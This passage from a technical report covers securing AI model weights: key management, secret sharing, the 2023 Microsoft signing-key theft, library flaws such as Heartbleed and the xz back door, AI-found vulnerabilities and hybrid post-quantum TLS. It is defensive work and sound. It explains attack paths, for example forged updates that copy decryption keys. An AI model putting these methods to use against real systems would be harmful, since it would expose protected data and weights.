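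Developers can narrow these permissions. Training machines need to wrap new data keys but seldom need to unwrap old ones, so most can do without permission to decrypt. The key service can also refuse requests from any machine except the serving machines. Counting requests is less useful, because a legitimate machine loading the whole model makes as many requests as a thief.

Programs also need credentials, and these are often easier to steal than people's. An engineer may have to touch a physical security key to log in, but a program that loads weights unattended has to authenticate by itself. If its password is stored in a configuration file, anyone who can read the file can use the password. Credentials that expire within an hour and work only from one machine are much less useful to a thief.

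### The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, describes the group as affiliated with China.

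Microsoft's login system gives each user a token, a small signed file that identifies the user to the mail server. The hackers had a copy of a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, so they could make tokens for anyone. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in the software that checked tokens, the mail servers of businesses and government departments also accepted tokens signed with it. The hackers could therefore get into essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

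Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key. One was that the attackers had a quantum computer that could break public-key cryptography, and another was that an insider had copied the key when Microsoft created it. The company had to consider such different explanations because a forged signature looks the same whether the attacker stole the private key or calculated it. A developer that discovered an attacker had its P-256 signing key would have the same difficulty.

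In September 2023 Microsoft said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records a program's memory when the program crashes. Microsoft soon realised it had not found a crash dump containing the key, but took six months to correct the statement. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

Microsoft suspects that the theft of the key is linked to an intrusion in 2021, but it produced no specific evidence for the connection. The same group had compromised the device of an engineer at a company that Microsoft then acquired, captured the engineer's login token, and reused it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as that employee. If this intrusion did lead to the key, the group had to steal an employee's access before it could steal the key.

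The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but that year it stopped rotating its consumer signing keys altogether after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It also had no alarm for keys that were too old. With regular rotation, the key would no longer have been valid in 2023. Rotation protects signing keys better than encryption keys, because a stolen signing key is useless for logging in once the servers reject it, while an old encryption key still decrypts any encrypted data the thief has already copied.

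The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using an alert it had written for a log of mailbox access. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers on a premium plan. Microsoft lacked the logs to trace the theft. The board recommended that cloud providers record all access to their private keys and keep the records for at least two years after a key expires. It also recommended rotating keys automatically (monthly, for example), storing them in isolated systems such as HSMs, and using separate keys for different customers.

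Another recommendation was to keep a database of every token issued, so that a forged token would have no matching entry. Google had adopted this where possible after an earlier attack. Amazon Web Services requires each request to carry a signature that authorises only one action. If a key service works this way, an intruder who intercepts a request to unwrap one data key cannot reuse the signature to unwrap another.

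Microsoft has since made several of these changes. In 2024 it moved the signing keys for consumer and business logins to hardware-based protection with automatic rotation, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). Microsoft also reported that about 95 per cent of the virtual machines that sign business logins used confidential computing by November 2025.

The hackers stole email, but the same method could expose model weights. A cloud key service has to rely on a login system to decide who may decrypt. If it accepted forged tokens, an attacker could pose as an authorised engineer and have the HSM unwrap the data keys, even if the HSM kept the wrapping key secure.

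### Requiring several people

A developer can require two people to log in and approve a request before the key service or HSM unwraps a key, so that one stolen login is not enough. Anthropic has a two-person rule for access to its weights. Such a rule depends on the software that enforces it, and it fails if one administrator can switch it off. People also can't approve every routine load on thousands of serving machines, so they would normally approve the loading program and any change to it.

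Secret sharing goes further, because nobody holds the whole key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir described how to divide a key among five people so that any three can restore it. Suppose the key is the number 9, and every result is the remainder after division by 23. The developer picks two random numbers, here 4 and 2, and calculates 9 + 4*x* + 2*x*² for each person:

| Person (*x*) | Result | Share (remainder) |
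|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 25 | 2 |
| 3 | 39 | 16 |
| 4 | 57 | 11 |
| 5 | 79 | 10 |

The developer then erases the key and the two random numbers. Any three shares determine the formula, and the key is its value at *x* = 0. For the first three people, the calculation is 3 × 15 − 3 × 2 + 16 = 55, which leaves a remainder of 9, the key. The last three people calculate 10 × 16 − 15 × 11 + 6 × 10, which is also 55. The multipliers depend only on which people take part.

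Two people together learn nothing about the key. The first two can calculate 3 × 15 − 3 × 2 = 39, but they still have to add the third person's share, which could be any number from 0 to 22. Each possibility gives a different key, so all 23 keys remain equally likely. Real systems use the same method with numbers of at least 256 bits.

When a key is split into five shares and any three can restore it, the developer can lose two shares and still recover the key, but not three. Three dishonest holders could also restore it without the other two. The whole key is exposed on the machine that splits it and on the machine that reassembles it, so secret sharing suits backups and rarely used master keys better than a wrapping key that serving machines need every hour.

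### Who holds the keys in the cloud

A developer that rents machines can keep its wrapping key in the provider's key service, or in an HSM that the developer controls, either at the provider's site or elsewhere.

| Location of the key | Who can use it | What the provider can hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's key service | Accounts the developer authorises, and the provider if its design allows | Decrypted weights, and the key if it can be exported |
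| Developer's HSM at the provider's site | Accounts the developer authorises, and anyone who steals their credentials | Encrypted weights, and whatever it can read on the developer's rented machines |
| Developer's HSM outside the provider | The same accounts, until the developer disconnects the HSM | The same |

The first arrangement is the easiest to run, but the provider's staff and software can undermine it. In the second, the HSM may reject the provider's commands, but the developer's programs run on the provider's machines and keep their HSM credentials in memory. A provider that read this memory could log in to the HSM as the developer.

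An outside HSM lets the developer keep its own log of key requests and stop releasing keys at any time. But if the connection to the HSM fails, the provider's machines can't load the model. Once the HSM has released the data keys to those machines, the provider may be able to read both the keys and the weights from memory. Some developers may make this harder by releasing keys only to machines that prove which software they are running.

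### What a government can order

A provider that holds a customer's keys may have to give them to the authorities. In early 2025 the FBI served a warrant on Microsoft in a fraud case in Guam, and the company supplied the recovery keys for three laptops encrypted with BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims* reports that Microsoft receives about 20 such requests a year. In many cases it can't supply the key because the user never stored a copy with the company.

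Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 goes further by letting the government give a company a "technical capability notice", which obliges it to maintain the means to supply data when the authorities have a warrant. The company may then have to change a system built to keep it from reading its customers' data.

The best-known case concerns Apple's online backups. By default, Apple keeps the encryption keys and can respond to legal requests. With Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting, only the user can decrypt most of the data. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* reports that Apple stopped offering this option to new British users in February 2025, after the government reportedly demanded access.

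The tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance powers initially planned to judge Apple's case on assumed facts, which neither side had to confirm. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that, under those assumed facts, the notice required Apple to "remove electronic protection where practicable" and applied to iCloud users worldwide. The police and intelligence services still needed warrants for particular people or investigations before they could open anyone's backup.

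A judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) describes what happened next. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new order in September, which reportedly covers only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

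In that judgment, dated 19 November 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The News' *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* quotes the tribunal's finding that the government had not shown that disclosure would damage national security. The tribunal has not yet decided whether to reveal what the notice requires. The parties expect a hearing on the case itself in the first half of 2027.

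The secrecy matters to an AI developer as much as the order does, because its cloud provider may not be free to warn it about an order affecting its weights. Companies that receive a notice are generally forbidden to disclose it. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Apple had needed British permission to discuss the matter with American officials, and that Britain had let the company brief the vice-president and attorney general but not Congress.

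If the developer keeps its keys outside the provider, a government that wants stored weights has to order the developer to decrypt them or order the provider to change its systems. The developer would at least know about an order addressed to it and could challenge it. An order to the provider might require it to capture the data keys or the weights while the model is loading, and the location of the HSM would then make little difference. No public case has tested whether British law could require this of a provider hosting an AI model.

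### When the generator was predictable

All of these controls assume that an attacker has to go through the developer, the provider or the HSM to get a key. An attacker who can predict the random number generator's output can calculate the key instead.

Suppose a developer has used such a generator since 2024, and a state copies an encrypted checkpoint in 2025. In 2027 the developer learns of the weakness, replaces the generator and re-encrypts all its weights under new keys. Checkpoints stolen after that are safe, but the state can still calculate the data keys from 2025 and decrypt its copy without leaving any record in the key service. It can recognise the right key because the authentication tag stored with each part of the checkpoint will match.

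Deleting the old keys doesn't help either, because the state can generate them again. If the data keys themselves are predictable, the developer has to encrypt the weights again. Rewrapping the data keys, which can be enough after a break in elliptic curves, is not enough here because an attacker can ignore the wrapping.

The number of exposed keys depends on the generator's weakness. If the generator started from only 32 unpredictable bits, an attacker can try every starting point and reproduce all the keys that followed. With Dual EC, the attacker first needs to see some raw output and can then calculate only later keys. A 12-byte nonce stored beside the weights would be too short, leaving about 160 bits to guess. The random values sent at the start of a TLS connection could be long enough if they come from the same generator.

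### Mixing several sources

A developer can reduce its dependence on any one source of random bits by combining several with XOR. If the processor supplies 1010 and an independent source supplies 0110, the result is 1100. An attacker who knows only the processor's bits still has to consider all 16 possible results, or all 2²⁵⁶ for a 256-bit key.

Combining random sources with XOR works if at least one source is fully unpredictable to the attacker and no other source's output can depend on it. A malicious processor that read 0110 before supplying its own bits could also supply 0110, making the result 0000, or choose different bits to force any other result.

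The developer can also combine several weak sources by hashing them together. Two independent sources with 32 and 40 unpredictable bits give 72 bits, which a state might still be able to search. The developer has to combine the sources before generating any keys. If it makes a key from the first source alone and adds the second later, an attacker who has data encrypted under the first key can find the 32 bits, then search for the other 40. That takes about a trillion guesses instead of nearly five billion trillion.

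Mixing sources of randomness does not fix a generator with a back door. The output of the Dual EC generator, for example, can reveal its next state however random the starting value was. To guard against this, the developer can run two unrelated generators and XOR their outputs. An attacker who can predict one still doesn't know the key, provided the other is sound and runs independently.

Data keys are easy to generate by mixing several sources of randomness, because they pass through the storage machine's memory anyway. This is harder for a wrapping key. If the HSM generates it internally, the key never leaves the device, but the developer depends on one manufacturer's generator. If the developer mixes several sources on another machine and imports the result, that machine briefly holds the whole key. Using an offline machine with two people watching is a reasonable choice for a key that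 protects every checkpoint.

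## Checking the software and hardware that encrypt

A cryptographic standard specifies what a program should calculate, but the programmer decides how to manage memory, how long each step takes and how to handle malformed input. An attacker can exploit a mistake in any of these without finding a weakness in the mathematics. The mistakes are hard to notice because the program still works. For example, if a library doesn't check the authentication tag in AES-GCM, it will still encrypt and decrypt every genuine file correctly.

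### Four documented failures

Heartbleed was a memory error in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. One side of a TLS connection could send a short message and its length, and the other would return the message to show it was still connected. From March 2012, OpenSSL did not check the stated length. If someone sent one byte and claimed to have sent 64 kilobytes, the server filled the rest of the reply with whatever was next in its memory. That could include passwords or the server's private key, and the request left no trace in ordinary logs. When researchers disclosed the flaw in April 2014, about 17 per cent of encrypted websites were vulnerable. Their owners had to replace their keys as well as the software, because they couldn't tell whether anyone had copied the keys.

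KyberSlash was a timing leak in early implementations of ML-KEM, including the official reference code. During decryption, the program took numbers that depended on the secret key and divided them by 3,329, and some processors take longer to divide some numbers than others. An attacker could send many specially chosen ciphertexts, time the responses and work out the key. In 2024 Daniel Bernstein and others recovered complete keys this way on two small processors, in minutes using one version of the leak and in a few hours using another. Programmers fixed the leak by replacing the division with operations that take the same time for every number.

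In 2026, Claude found a missing certificate check in wolfSSL, a library common in embedded devices. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, an attacker who knew only the public key of a trusted elliptic-curve certificate authority could forge a certificate for any server, and wolfSSL would accept it as if the attacker had the authority's private key. An AI developer using wolfSSL could have sent its weights to an impostor over a properly encrypted connection. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), a record published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affected only installations that had also enabled EdDSA or ML-DSA, which are newer signature methods.

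Someone deliberately hid malicious code in xz, a compression tool. On some Linux systems, the remote login service loads part of xz. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for about two years and became one of its maintainers. Two versions released in early 2024 then contained hidden code that let the holder of a particular private key run commands on those systems without a valid login. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz. By then the code had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora, but few production servers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

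### What assurance can establish

Developers can use several kinds of evidence that their encryption software works as intended.

| Form of assurance | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 validation | One version of a module runs approved algorithms correctly in tests and follows rules for handling keys | A weak standard, mistakes the tests do not trigger, code outside the module |
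| Open source code | Anyone can look for mistakes | Mistakes nobody has looked for, and changes made before the program reached the user |
| Reproducible builds | The finished program matches the published source code | Mistakes or planted code in the source |
| Formal verification | A mathematical proof that the code meets a written specification | Errors in the specification, and code the proof leaves out |
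| Independent audit | What specialists found in the parts they examined | What they overlooked, and later changes |

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules. A module can be a whole HSM or only the part of a software library that does the core calculations. Accredited laboratories test the module, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart issue the certificate. Most of the flaws that OpenSSL fixed in 2026 were outside its validated module, so a company could truthfully say it used validated encryption while running vulnerable software.

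Flaws also occur inside the module. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists seven flaws published on 7 April 2026, two of which affected the validated code. The more serious one could send leftover memory contents to a malicious peer, much as Heartbleed did. A corrected module normally has to be certified again. Until then, a company that must use certified software may have to choose between the certified version and the corrected one.

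Validation also assumes that the standard itself is secure. Laboratories certified dozens of products containing Dual_EC_DRBG, and the NSA had wanted existing devices that used its constants to be eligible for validation, as Bernstein and colleagues report. OpenSSL's module was certified even though its Dual EC code could not run without failing a self-test.

The code that caused Heartbleed was public for two years before anyone reported the mistake. Other flaws have lasted much longer. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Deleting code is often safer than checking it. BoringSSL, Google's slimmed-down version of OpenSSL, was unaffected by the most serious OpenSSL flaw of June 2026 because its programmers had removed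 the affected code years earlier, according to its *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026).

With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the source code and get the same program, bit for bit. This would help against an attack like the one on the American software company SolarWinds in 2020. Hackers working for Russian intelligence inserted code while the company was building its network management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed the signed result. An independent build from the clean source would not have matched it. In xz, however, the build instructions that activated the hidden code were in the release archive but not in the project's public repository. Anyone who rebuilt the program from the archive would have reproduced the back door, and would have had to compare the archive with the repository to find the difference.

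Formal verification gives the strongest evidence that encryption software is correct, but only for what the proof covers. A proof that a cipher is correct does not rule out bugs in the program that uses it. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports sixteen bugs in and around libraries from Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified cryptography. Some were in the formal specifications, and others were in TLS software, including a client that did not check certificates and encryption that silently dropped its authentication tag.

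What an audit finds depends on the auditors' skill and time. wolfSSL has about two million lines of code, and the company behind it already used outside reviewers, compliance audits, automated tests and other AI models. Claude Mythos Preview still found flaws that led to eight published vulnerability records.

Hardware is harder to inspect because its design is usually secret and a buyer can't recompile a chip. In 2024 the researcher Thomas Roche showed that someone with brief physical access to a YubiKey 5, a popular login device, could recover a private key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The flaw, a timing difference in code from the chip maker Infineon, went undetected through about 80 high-level security certifications over 14 years. Owners couldn't fix it with an update, so those concerned about the risk had to replace the device.

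Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts to rank areas for improvement. The experts ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. Gekker and colleagues say companies still need to design and build the module.

### What AI models found in 2026

AI systems began finding flaws in cryptographic libraries faster than their maintainers were used to. On 27 January, OpenSSL fixed twelve flaws, all of which the security company AISLE had reported after analysing the code with its AI system. OpenSSL rated one High, one Moderate and ten Low. The High-rated flaw was a memory error that could crash a program when it opened a malicious encrypted message, and might let the attacker run code on the machine. The attacker did not need a valid key because the error occurred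 before the program authenticated the message.

The most serious flaw that OpenSSL (2026) disclosed in its 9 June advisory was also a memory error that might let an attacker run code. Thai Duong of the security firm Calif.io found it with Claude, and OpenSSL rated it High. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported a flaw, rated Moderate, in OpenSSL's implementation of AES-OCB, an alternative to GCM. The software ignored the nonce that a program supplied and used the same one for every message under a key, so the messages were no longer secret. This flaw affected only programs that used a function OpenSSL advises against, and it did not affect TLS.

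In August, *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) listed nine more flaws, three rated Moderate and six rated Low. Filipe Casal of the security firm Trail of Bits found two of the Low ones in collaboration with OpenAI.

Anthropic (2026) publishes the vulnerability records that have resulted from its own search of open source software. On 2 November the list included 18 for widely used cryptographic libraries:

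| Library | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolfSSL | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| OpenSSL | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Botan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NSS | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| libssh2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| libgcrypt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The OpenSSL record describes the flaw Duong found, which OpenSSL rated High. Two of the wolfSSL records come from one finding. Several wolfSSL flaws let altered data pass as genuine, including one that affected only messages longer than 4 GiB, a size that weight files often exceed. The libgcrypt flaw was in its ML-DSA code. Like KyberSlash, it suggests that software for the new post-quantum standards will need time to mature.

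Severity ratings describe a typical user, so an AI developer can't rely on them to decide what to fix first. OpenSSL rated two other flaws Low in early 2026 that could have mattered a great deal to someone handling weights:

- A command-line tool signed only the first 16 MB of a file when it used Ed25519 or ML-DSA. If a developer had signed a 64 MB part of a checkpoint directly and checked it with the same tool, an intruder could have changed the last 48 MB unnoticed.
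- Some servers set up to prefer hybrid key exchange could use an elliptic curve alone, even though both sides supported the hybrid. The connection worked normally, but an attacker who recorded it would need to break only the curve.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

A published patch protects everyone who installs it, but also shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave the AI model Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 that looked exploitable and produced a working attack for more than half of those. A company that takes weeks to install an update therefore runs a greater risk than it used to.

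Maintainers are also falling behind. By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open source projects of all kinds and knew of fixes for 97, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November it had reported 5,087, and maintainers had fixed 629. The share fixed had doubled to about 12 per cent, but the number still open had tripled to nearly 4,500. Some of those may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent more than 3,000 reports without an independent check, though outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they did check.

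The figures don't measure Anthropic's own contribution exactly. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, notes that some fixes predate Anthropic's reports and that AISLE had found and fixed one OpenSSL flaw first. These overlaps are also a warning, because if several people can find the same flaw, a state that keeps its discoveries secret can probably find it too. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote in remarks quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) that duplicate reports, in which two people have found the same bug, now arrive daily. OpenSSL received four separate reports of one forged-message flaw between March and May 2026.

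Defenders have a lasting advantage in new code because they can examine it before anyone uses it. OpenSSL's maintainers already run AISLE's system on proposed changes, and in 2025 it caught several vulnerabilities before release. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, though attackers may gain first. Anthropic has an interest in that forecast because it sells AI models, but the reasoning is plausible for actively maintained software.

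For an AI developer, the balance depends on how quickly it can update each part of its system. It can install a corrected library on its own servers within a day, but its HSMs and network equipment often contain the same libraries, and it may have to wait months for the manufacturers to release updates.

### From a root key to the running library

To install corrections safely, a machine has to distinguish genuine software from an attacker's version. It does so with a chain of signatures:

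1. During manufacture, the chip maker stores a public key, or a fingerprint of one, in memory that nobody can rewrite. This is the root key.
2. When the machine starts, a small permanent program in the chip uses the root key to check the first piece of firmware, the software built into the device.
3. The firmware checks the next piece of software, and so on until the operating system is running.
4. Before installing an update to the encryption library, the operating system checks the publisher's signature.

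Each step relies on the one before, so an attacker who can replace the firmware can skip the later checks. At the last step, many systems check a library when they install it but not each time it runs, so an intruder with administrator rights can change it after installation.

If a signature algorithm becomes unsafe, the developer can replace it in the operating system with an ordinary update, but cannot change the permanent program in the chip. If that program can check only P-256 signatures, it will go on accepting them, and no update can make it check ML-DSA. Even a chip with some spare capacity may not have enough, because the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. The NSA warned in December 2026, in a statement quoted by The Block, that such algorithms "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime".

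### How a broken signature exposes weights under sound AES

Suppose an attacker can calculate P-256 private keys from public keys, and the publisher of an encryption library signs its updates with P-256. The publisher's public key is on every machine that uses the library, so the attacker can easily get it.

1. The attacker calculates the publisher's private key.
2. The attacker adds a few lines to the library that copy each data key when a program decrypts weights, and signs the altered version.
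3. The false update reaches one of the developer's serving machines. The signature is valid, so the machine installs it.
4. The next time the machine loads the model, the HSM unwraps the data keys as usual and the altered library copies them.

AES and the HSM have both worked correctly. An attacker could use the same method against the HSM itself, with false firmware that lets it export the wrapping key.

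The attacker still needs a way to deliver the update. That could mean taking over the publisher's download server or an administrator's account, intercepting the developer's connection, or tampering with equipment before it arrives. The altered version must also work on the target's hardware and carry a version number the machine will accept. Finally, an attacker that already has the encrypted weights only has to get the data keys out of the building. Otherwise, it has to get the whole model out.

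A state has already carried out an attack of this kind. Flame, spyware that researchers discovered in 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East, carried a forged certificate that made its code appear to come from Microsoft. Its makers forged the certificate by exploiting MD5, a hash function that researchers had known to be weak since 2004, with an unpublished variant of a known attack. They still needed access to the local network, where a computer that Flame had already infected intercepted requests for Windows updates from other computers and supplied the spyware instead. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame.

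A developer can make forged updates harder to install by downloading each update once, examining it, and allowing its machines to install only files whose fingerprint matches the examined copy. It can also require two signatures based on different mathematics, or check that the update appears in a public log of everything the publisher has released, which would not list a forged update even if its signature were valid.

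An attacker who learns to forge signatures in 2031 can't go back and install a false update in 2026, so signatures have no equivalent of "harvest now, decrypt later". If the developer replaces the signature algorithm before anyone can forge its signatures, earlier updates stay safe. Devices that cannot change their root key remain exposed until the developer removes them.

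## Transferring weights and data between companies

A developer can decide who holds the keys and which software runs on its own machines. When it sends weights to another company, it has to trust the connection during the transfer and the recipient afterward.

Most weights that leave a developer go to a cloud provider. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes two ways of hosting a model. In the first, the developer rents virtual machines, accelerators, storage and key management, and builds its own service on top. The developer's own program receives the weights, although it runs on the provider's hardware. In the second, the provider runs the service and receives the weights. An eavesdropper sees the same encrypted connection in both cases, but in the second the developer has given the provider a readable copy of the weights.

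Companies that license a model to run on their own hardware also get the files outright. Outside evaluators seldom need them. In July 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced a study with OpenAI of GPT-4o's biological risks. Such a study depends on the model's answers, which a developer can supply through an API. Training data mostly goes from suppliers and labelling contractors to the developer. The supplier may have weaker security than the developer, as in the April 2026 intrusion at data-labelling vendors.

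### Two transfers on the public record

The best-known delivery of frontier weights was made by hand rather than over a network. In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers at other national laboratories would also be able to use the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). In May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of the model o3, according to a passage from Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) that van der Weij quotes on LessWrong. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that Venado was running o3 on a classified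 network by late August.

The public knows about the guards and the locked cases, but not whether OpenAI encrypted the disks, who held the key, or what happened to the disks afterwards. OpenAI usually keeps its weights, and it probably made an exception here because scientists on a classified network cannot send questions to an outside API.

In the second case, the same laboratory and two others hold nuclear weapons data that they cannot simply pool. Sandia Lab News (2025) reports that the three have built a prototype that trains a shared language model without moving the data. They use federated learning, in which each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the weights. A coordinator typically averages the weights and sends the result back for another round of training.

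This arrangement keeps the data on site but sends weights across the network repeatedly, so an eavesdropper has many transfers to record. A model can also memorise passages of its training text. The laboratories therefore have to guard weights trained on secret data about as carefully as the data itself.

### How a TLS 1.3 connection works

Most transfers between companies go over a network, and TLS is the usual protection. The current version is TLS 1.3. Suppose a developer's server connects to a cloud provider to upload a checkpoint:

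1. The developer's server makes a new private key for this connection, computes the public key and sends it. With X25519, the key-agreement method that uses Curve25519, the public key is 32 bytes long.
2. The provider's server does the same and replies with its own new public key. Each side combines its private key with the other's public key and gets the same shared secret. Everything after this point is encrypted.
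3. The provider's server sends its certificate, which contains the provider's long-term public key and a certificate authority's signature. It also signs a fingerprint of all the messages so far with the matching private key. The developer's server checks both signatures.
4. Both sides run the shared secret and the fingerprint through a hash-based function to produce session keys, one for each direction. They exchange a short check value to confirm that nobody has altered the earlier messages.
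5. The developer's server splits the checkpoint into records of up to 16 KB and encrypts each one, for example with AES-256-GCM.

In this basic form, only the provider proves its identity. When sending weights, the developer's server should also present a certificate, because otherwise the provider has to identify the sender by a weaker means, such as a password.

The provider uses its long-term key only to sign, not to encrypt, and both sides erase their one-time private keys when the connection ends. A thief who steals the provider's long-term key in 2028 can therefore pose as the provider, but can't decrypt a connection recorded in 2026. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. Older versions of TLS also allowed the client to encrypt a secret to the server's long-term RSA key, so anyone who stole that key could decrypt every recorded connection that had used this option. TLS 1.3 removed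 it.

Forward secrecy protects against stolen keys, but not against an attacker who recorded the transfer and can compute a private key from a public one, because the recording contains both one-time public keys. It also fails if either side doesn't erase its one-time private key or generates it with a predictable random number generator.

TLS protects data only as far as the machine where the connection ends. In many data centres that is a load balancer, a device that spreads incoming connections over several servers. If it decrypts the checkpoint and forwards it unencrypted, anyone on the internal network can read the weights.

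### Recording 27 minutes of traffic

Uploading a 2 TB checkpoint at 10 gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes. Someone who taps the line can store a recording of the whole transfer on one ordinary hard disk. Encryption doesn't hide the size or timing of a transfer, so a connection that runs at full speed for half an hour between an AI company and its cloud provider is easy to pick out.

If the two servers used X25519 alone, the attacker needs to compute only one private key, from either of the 32-byte public keys in the first two messages. With that key, the attacker can derive the shared secret and then the session keys, which decrypt all 2 TB.

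Changing the session key during the upload does not help. To stay within the safe limits of AES-GCM, a TLS connection should change its key after about 24 million full-size records, or 390 GB, so this upload needs six keys. But TLS makes each new key by hashing the previous one, without a fresh key agreement, so the attacker who has the first key can calculate the other five.

Splitting the upload across connections helps a little. With 30 parts on 30 connections, the attacker has to find 30 private keys. But the best published method for elliptic curves reuses much of the work, so finding 30 keys on the same curve takes only about five and a half times as long as finding one. The saving could be larger or smaller with an unpublished method.

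### How long the weights have to stay secret

Recording an encrypted transfer is useful to an attacker if they can break the encryption before the contents lose their value. Suppose a developer sends weights at the end of 2026 using X25519 alone for key exchange, and the weights stay valuable for three years. An attacker who can first compute the private keys at the end of 2028 gets a model with a year of value left, but by 2031 the model would have little value.

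The three-year figure is a guess. The weights may lose their commercial value sooner as rivals release better models. But developers often build new products on an old base model, so an attacker with the old weights can study them at leisure to find attacks that also work on the newer products.

A developer has to count the time its weights must stay secret from its last transfer without post-quantum encryption. British and American officials aim to finish the move to post-quantum cryptography by the start of 2031, according to Arab News, while some experts think quantum computers capable of breaking current encryption could arrive sooner. If weights must stay secret for three years, a company that used X25519 alone until 2031 would need the weights it sent in December 2030 to stay secret until December 2033. Under OpenAI and Anthropic's plan to finish in the first half of 2027, that period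 would end by mid-2030.

All of this assumes that the attack is still in the future. If a state can already break 256-bit curves, which the evidence from December 2026 makes at least possible, it does not need to wait. Valsorda puts key agreement first in his advice to engineers because he expects that attackers might be able to read old connections much sooner than anyone had planned.

Cloud providers will also have to change their systems, since both ends of a transfer must support the new method. Arab News reports that the cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle signed a statement with OpenAI and Anthropic backing the government's guidance. The internet company Cloudflare also signed. Its head, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been briefed and called it "a big deal".

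### Adding ML-KEM to the key agreement

The remedy that is already available is hybrid key exchange. Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, in *RFC 10024*, an internet standard from August 2026, define three hybrids for TLS 1.3. The most widely used, X25519MLKEM768, runs X25519 and the middle-sized version of ML-KEM side by side:

1. The client sends a 1,184-byte ML-KEM public key along with its 32-byte X25519 public key.
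2. The server picks a random value and uses the ML-KEM public key to hide it in a 1,088-byte ciphertext. It sends this with its own 32-byte X25519 key.
3. The client recovers the random value with its ML-KEM private key. Both sides derive a 32-byte secret from it.
4. They also calculate the 32-byte X25519 secret as before.
5. They join the two into one 64-byte secret, ML-KEM's part first, and derive the session keys from all of it.

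An attacker who breaks X25519 learns the last 32 bytes of the 64-byte combined secret. The first 32, which come from ML-KEM, could still be any of 2²⁵⁶ values. Because the hash-based function mixes all 64 bytes, knowing half of them reveals nothing about the session keys. The same is true if the attacker breaks only ML-KEM, so recovering the keys requires breaking both for the same connection.

A developer worried only about elliptic curves still has a reason to keep one in the hybrid key exchange. Cryptographers are not completely certain about lattices either, as Bortzmeyer (2026) notes in *RFC 10024*, a French commentary on the standard, and Anthropic's lattice results have not removed that doubt. The elliptic curve, X25519, adds 64 bytes to the exchange, and the whole hybrid adds just over 2 KB to a 2 TB upload.

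The other two hybrids use curves from NIST:

| Hybrid | Client sends | Server sends |
|---|---|---|
| X25519 with ML-KEM-768 | 1,216 bytes | 1,120 bytes |
| P-256 with ML-KEM-768 | 1,249 bytes | 1,153 bytes |
| P-384 with ML-KEM-1024 | 1,665 bytes | 1,665 bytes |

The P-256 version exists mainly for organisations whose rules require government-approved methods for both parts. For weights, the third hybrid looks like the best choice where both companies can configure it. It pairs a stronger curve with the largest version of ML-KEM, the only version the NSA allows for national security systems. The extra kilobyte or so hardly matters when a connection carries terabytes. Web browsers have more reason to prefer the smaller hybrids because they open many short connections.

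### When a hybrid does not protect

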